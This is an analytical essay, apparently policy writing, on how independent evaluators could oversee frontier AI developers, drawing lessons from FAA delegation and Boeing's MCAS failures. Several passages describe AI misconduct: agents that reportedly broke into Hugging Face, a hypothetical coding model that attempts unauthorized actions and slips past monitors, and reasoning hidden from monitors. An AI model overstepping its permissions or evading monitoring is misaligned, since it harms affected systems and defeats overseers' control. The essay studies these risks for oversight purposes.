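On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

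1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure that the company acts on them.

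The first two layers closely resemble the two kinds of independent check that EASA requires for a design organisation approval. EASA can revoke that approval, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord also doesn't specify how auditors should carry out their reviews, so one company could hire an auditor for a week and another for a year, and both would have kept their promise.

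The Federal Trade Commission might provide a little indirect enforcement, since it is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It could probably bring a deception case against a company that advertised an audit it never had, but it would have a much harder time challenging a shallow audit that the company described honestly.

The board committee is the only layer that might be able to stop a release, because directors can overrule managers. But the committee depends on what the lower layers report. At Boeing, engineers' doubts about MCAS apparently didn't reach even the MAX program's chief project engineer, so a board committee would have had nothing to act on.

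Two states have gone further than the accord by passing laws. Illinois now has a law on safety audits, and California has created a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Validating auditors resembles the FAA's first step with a DER, deciding whether the person is qualified. But unlike a DER, an auditor who has only been validated by a state doesn't represent the government, and if developers can choose among validated auditors, they can favor the lenient ones.

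### A regulator that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization, funded by the brokerage industry, that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

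The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would consult developers on its first tests, then develop the expertise to write its own, which it would keep secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

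The administration was considering something similar. In July 2026 the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook described a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. They found that the regulator's funding, the tests it would run and the SEC's role were unclear. By the end of September the White House had signed the voluntary accord, which creates no regulator.

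This model faces constitutional objections. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law even though nobody appointed its officials in the way the Constitution requires. The Cato Institute points out that an "AI FINRA" might write standards, accredit auditors, inspect companies and judge violations, and that these functions don't all raise the same constitutional problem. The FAA's approach is probably less exposed to the objection, because its delegates only make findings and the agency issues the certificate itself.

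### Which of these resemble aviation's delegates

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Whom it represents | What it may see | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR employs the team; Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that depend on it financially | METR | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | No, but it can publish |
| Accord's internal team | The company | The company | The company | The company's controls and monitoring | Only if managers agree |
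| Accord's external auditor | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Itself | Not specified | No |
| Accord's board committee | The board | The company | The company | Reports from the other layers | Yes, if the board backs it |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body chooses its own staff | Mostly the industry | The body, under federal oversight | The model, up to 30 days before release | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass |

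METR's team is closest to a consultant DER, who may also work for competing clients. It is more financially independent than a DER, whose client pays for the work. But a DER's finding counts as the FAA's, whereas METR's has no legal effect, so METR has to rely on publicity.

As in an ODA unit, the company chooses and pays the members of the accord's internal team, but they have no legal duty to a public authority. Hassabis's body would be more like an ODA for a whole industry once its tests became mandatory, because legal permission would depend on a private organization's decisions. No single developer would control its employees' salaries, which is an advantage over Boeing's ODA. Whether the body had a real authority behind it would depend on how closely a federal agency checked its work.

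That is difficult in such a small industry. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might begin with a handful. If five companies supply nearly all its money, losing one would seriously harm its finances, and each company knows that.

### How the MAX failures could happen again

On the MAX, the FAA's engineers didn't know how MCAS had changed. METR's access makes a comparable gap less likely, but the limits on that access could matter. If a developer changed a model's architecture so that it did more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, evaluators who didn't know about the change would see the company's monitors catching fewer problems and might attribute this to better behavior. Anthropic can choose to explain the architecture in such a case, but it would first have to recognize that the detail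 mattered to the evaluators' assessment.

Written records can also mislead evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that developers could satisfy a rule requiring risk reports without revealing much. He accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy for itself. Having two documents isn't necessarily deceptive, since a law may require different content from what a company wants in its own policy. But Boeing gave the FAA summaries and kept the assumptions behind them in internal documents, so evaluators should ask for the version that the engineers use.

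There is some evidence that outsiders can be competent evaluators. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities, even though the system's builders knew it much better. This counts somewhat against the strong form of Downer's argument, that only people who build a technology can judge it, but METR's employee needed inside access to do the work.

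The team's small size is a bigger worry. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, and notes that big banks get larger teams of examiners. Krell sells security services, but his point is hard to dispute, because the FAA office overseeing Boeing's ODA was several times larger and still had too few people.

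An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own a stake in the company or depend on it for money, which removes the kind of pressure Boeing could put on its unit members through their pay. But METR needs access, and a developer that dislikes its reports could stop giving it. Evaluators who hope for a job at a frontier company also have a reason to soften their criticism. A developer can also influence a report in subtler ways. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and removed nonpublic information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That may well be true, but tone and emphasis affect whether a busy official reads a finding as urgent.

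More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

Escalation is the weakest part of the present arrangements. METR can publish a warning, but writing a careful report and settling the redactions takes time, and a model can do harm within hours. METR also has no official to call who could hold a release. The proposed company minders would recreate a problem from Boeing's ODA, where the company learned of its unit members' conversations with the FAA. An employee is unlikely to tell an evaluator about an embarrassing test while a manager's colleague is in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which is probably the best available remedy. Several people at Boeing knew of the ten-second simulator result, and an outsider could most easily have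 learned of it from one of them.

### A model that changes after the evaluator has signed off

Suppose a developer asks an embedded evaluator in March to assess a coding model. The model has no internet access, a person approves each change it suggests to a program, and an automated monitor looks for attempts by the model to exceed its permissions. The evaluator examines this setup and reports that the risk of a serious unauthorized action is low.

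In June the developer gives the same model a web browser and the password to a cloud computing account, and lets it work for three days at a time. A person now approves only the finished product. The model's weights and benchmark scores are the same as in March.

The risk may be very different. Say the model tries to exceed its permissions once in every 100,000 actions. In March it took a million actions a month, so it made about ten attempts, and the human reviewers and the monitor together caught nine. In June it takes 50 million actions a month and makes about 500 attempts. Even if the monitor alone still catches nine out of ten, 50 succeed each month instead of one, and each can do more damage because the model can now reach the internet. The evaluator measured the model correctly in March, but the conclusion about risk no longer holds.

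This is close to what Boeing did when it extended MCAS to low speeds and left the old safety assessment in place. Like the MAX's angle-of-attack sensor, the monitor hasn't changed, so a review limited to the changes could skip it even though much more now depends on it.

| Arrangement | Who must learn of the June change | Who can reopen the March finding |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification, if it covered such a model | The FAA, unless the change is minor; the FAA can reject that classification | The FAA |
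| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has announced no specific duty to tell METR, though METR's staff may notice | METR, by publishing a new assessment |
| White House accord | At most the company's own team, its auditor and its board committee | The company |
| Hassabis's standards body | His proposal covers review before release and serious vulnerabilities found later, but doesn't mention changed permissions | Unclear |
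| American AI Security Act, if it passes | The NSA, if the modification is "substantial" | The NSA, in a new review |

In most of these cases, the developer makes the first judgment about whether the change matters. It would be safer to write the March finding so that nobody has to make that judgment. The evaluator could list the conditions under which the finding holds: which tools the model can use, which accounts it can enter, how long it can run, how many copies can work at once and who approves its actions. If the developer exceeds any of these limits, the finding would lapse.

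Developers change permissions constantly, so a finding this strict could lapse every week. To prevent that, the evaluator could test the model at the upper end of a range, such as a running time of 24 hours, and approve the whole range in advance. For a change beyond the range, the developer would have to tell both the evaluator and a public official before switching it on. Either should be able to reopen the finding, even if the developer has changed nothing, for example after somebody discovers a new jailbreak. Meanwhile, the developer can restore the March settings. That is much less disruptive than grounding a fleet of aircraft, and it removes the main excuse for leaving a doubtful change in place during a dispute.

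Customers complicate this because they can widen the model's permissions without the developer doing anything, for example by connecting it to their own payment system. The developer could use its software to limit what customers may connect, and the evaluator could assess the model under the loosest settings a customer can choose.

### Whether to delegate now or wait

One view is that delegation is unavoidable. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, former NSA chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen and two colleagues write that the expertise needed to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). They add that no institution, public or private, has evaluated these models at scale. If Congress allowed only government employees to make findings, the government would still have to find people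 able to make them. The FAA has faced this problem for decades, even though new airliners appear far less often than new AI models.

The opposite view is that delegation should wait until a public body can check the delegates. The FAA's history supports this view, since the number of designees grew much faster than the staff who supervised them. Once an agency depends on its delegates, it is very hard to take the work back, and by then the agency may no longer have engineers who would recognize a bad finding.

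Representative Josh Gottheimer's objection about outside testers' capacity and security clearances belongs with this second view, though he accepts that they can help developers assess their models. The concern about clearances is strong for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the best test may be secret, but much weaker for questions such as whether a company followed its own procedures for monitoring agents. The government can also clear private evaluators, as it already does for defense contractors.

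Capacity is a problem for the government too. Gottheimer's own bill includes an exception for missed deadlines, which makes sense only if the NSA might miss one.

There is little reason to delay embedding evaluators who observe and publish, because they don't replace any official. A finding that legally permits a release is different, because a mistaken one would carry the government's approval. Congress should not give evaluators the power to make such findings until a public supervisor has enough specialists to repeat a sample of them. Lawfare argues for building such a supervisor around CAISI's evaluation staff and separating them from the part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary standards.

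One risk of starting with observers is that companies may point to their evaluators as proof that they don't need regulation, and legislators may believe them. The Washington Examiner essay presents the history of brokers as reassuring. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, which shows that a voluntary system can become compulsory, but also that the change can take a long time. Amodei, at least, is asking Congress to go beyond voluntary access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments and audits.

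### Designing the evaluator's job

Nguyen and colleagues offer the most detailed design, which separates three jobs and funds them differently. Neutral sources, with no money from AI companies, would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. They say any agreement should tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models a company uses only internally, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either one. They also want rules for handling classified findings in place before the first one appears, and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluation becomes a career of its own.

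Aviation supports most of this, with two reservations. First, industry engineers helped write DO-178C, but the authorities could reject weak work on real projects. That power may protect a standard better than neutral funding for the committee that writes it, though the case for neutral funding is much stronger where no such authority exists. Second, the paper recommends certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously, because a test of one model at one moment soon goes out of date. That is sensible for AI, but Boeing followed an approved process on the MAX and still produced a dangerous function, so evaluators would need to test the models too.

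Boeing's record suggests some more specific protections:

| What went wrong | A safeguard for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| The ten-second result stayed in Boeing's internal documents | Evaluators can search test records and interview staff in private, and the developer must report any result that contradicts an assumption in its risk assessment |
| Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents | The developer keeps one current description of each model's tools, permissions and safeguards |
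| Unit members had to raise doubts inside the company first | Evaluators and employees can contact a named public official without telling the company |
| FAA managers overruled their own specialists | An official who overrules an evaluator gives written reasons |
| FAA inspectors recorded which process they had checked only when they found a problem | Evaluators also list what they examined without finding anything, and what they didn't examine |
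| The FAA had no criteria for returning authority to Boeing | The public body publishes in advance what would make it stop relying on an evaluator, and what would restore its trust |

METR has already promised something like the fifth of these, since its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and limits of its work. A developer could adopt several of the others now without a new law.

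Two more safeguards need a public body. The first is to reserve the most dangerous questions for that body, as Congress did for critical aircraft features after the MAX. An AI authority could refuse to delegate a finding that relies on human supervision until it had checked how often tired reviewers catch a bad action. The second is to repeat the work behind a random sample of evaluators' findings without seeing their conclusions. This should be easier for automated tests of an AI model than for aircraft designs, because officials can rerun the same software.

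The hardest choice is who assigns the evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the public body assigned the teams, a company couldn't reward a friendly evaluator with more work. Regular rotation would also keep evaluators from growing too close to the company they examine. But an evaluator who leaves after a year takes with her much of what made her useful, her knowledge of how that company's systems work. Replacing a third of each team every year might preserve enough of that knowledge, though in a team of six, two newcomers would be learning the company's systems while the other four did most of the work.
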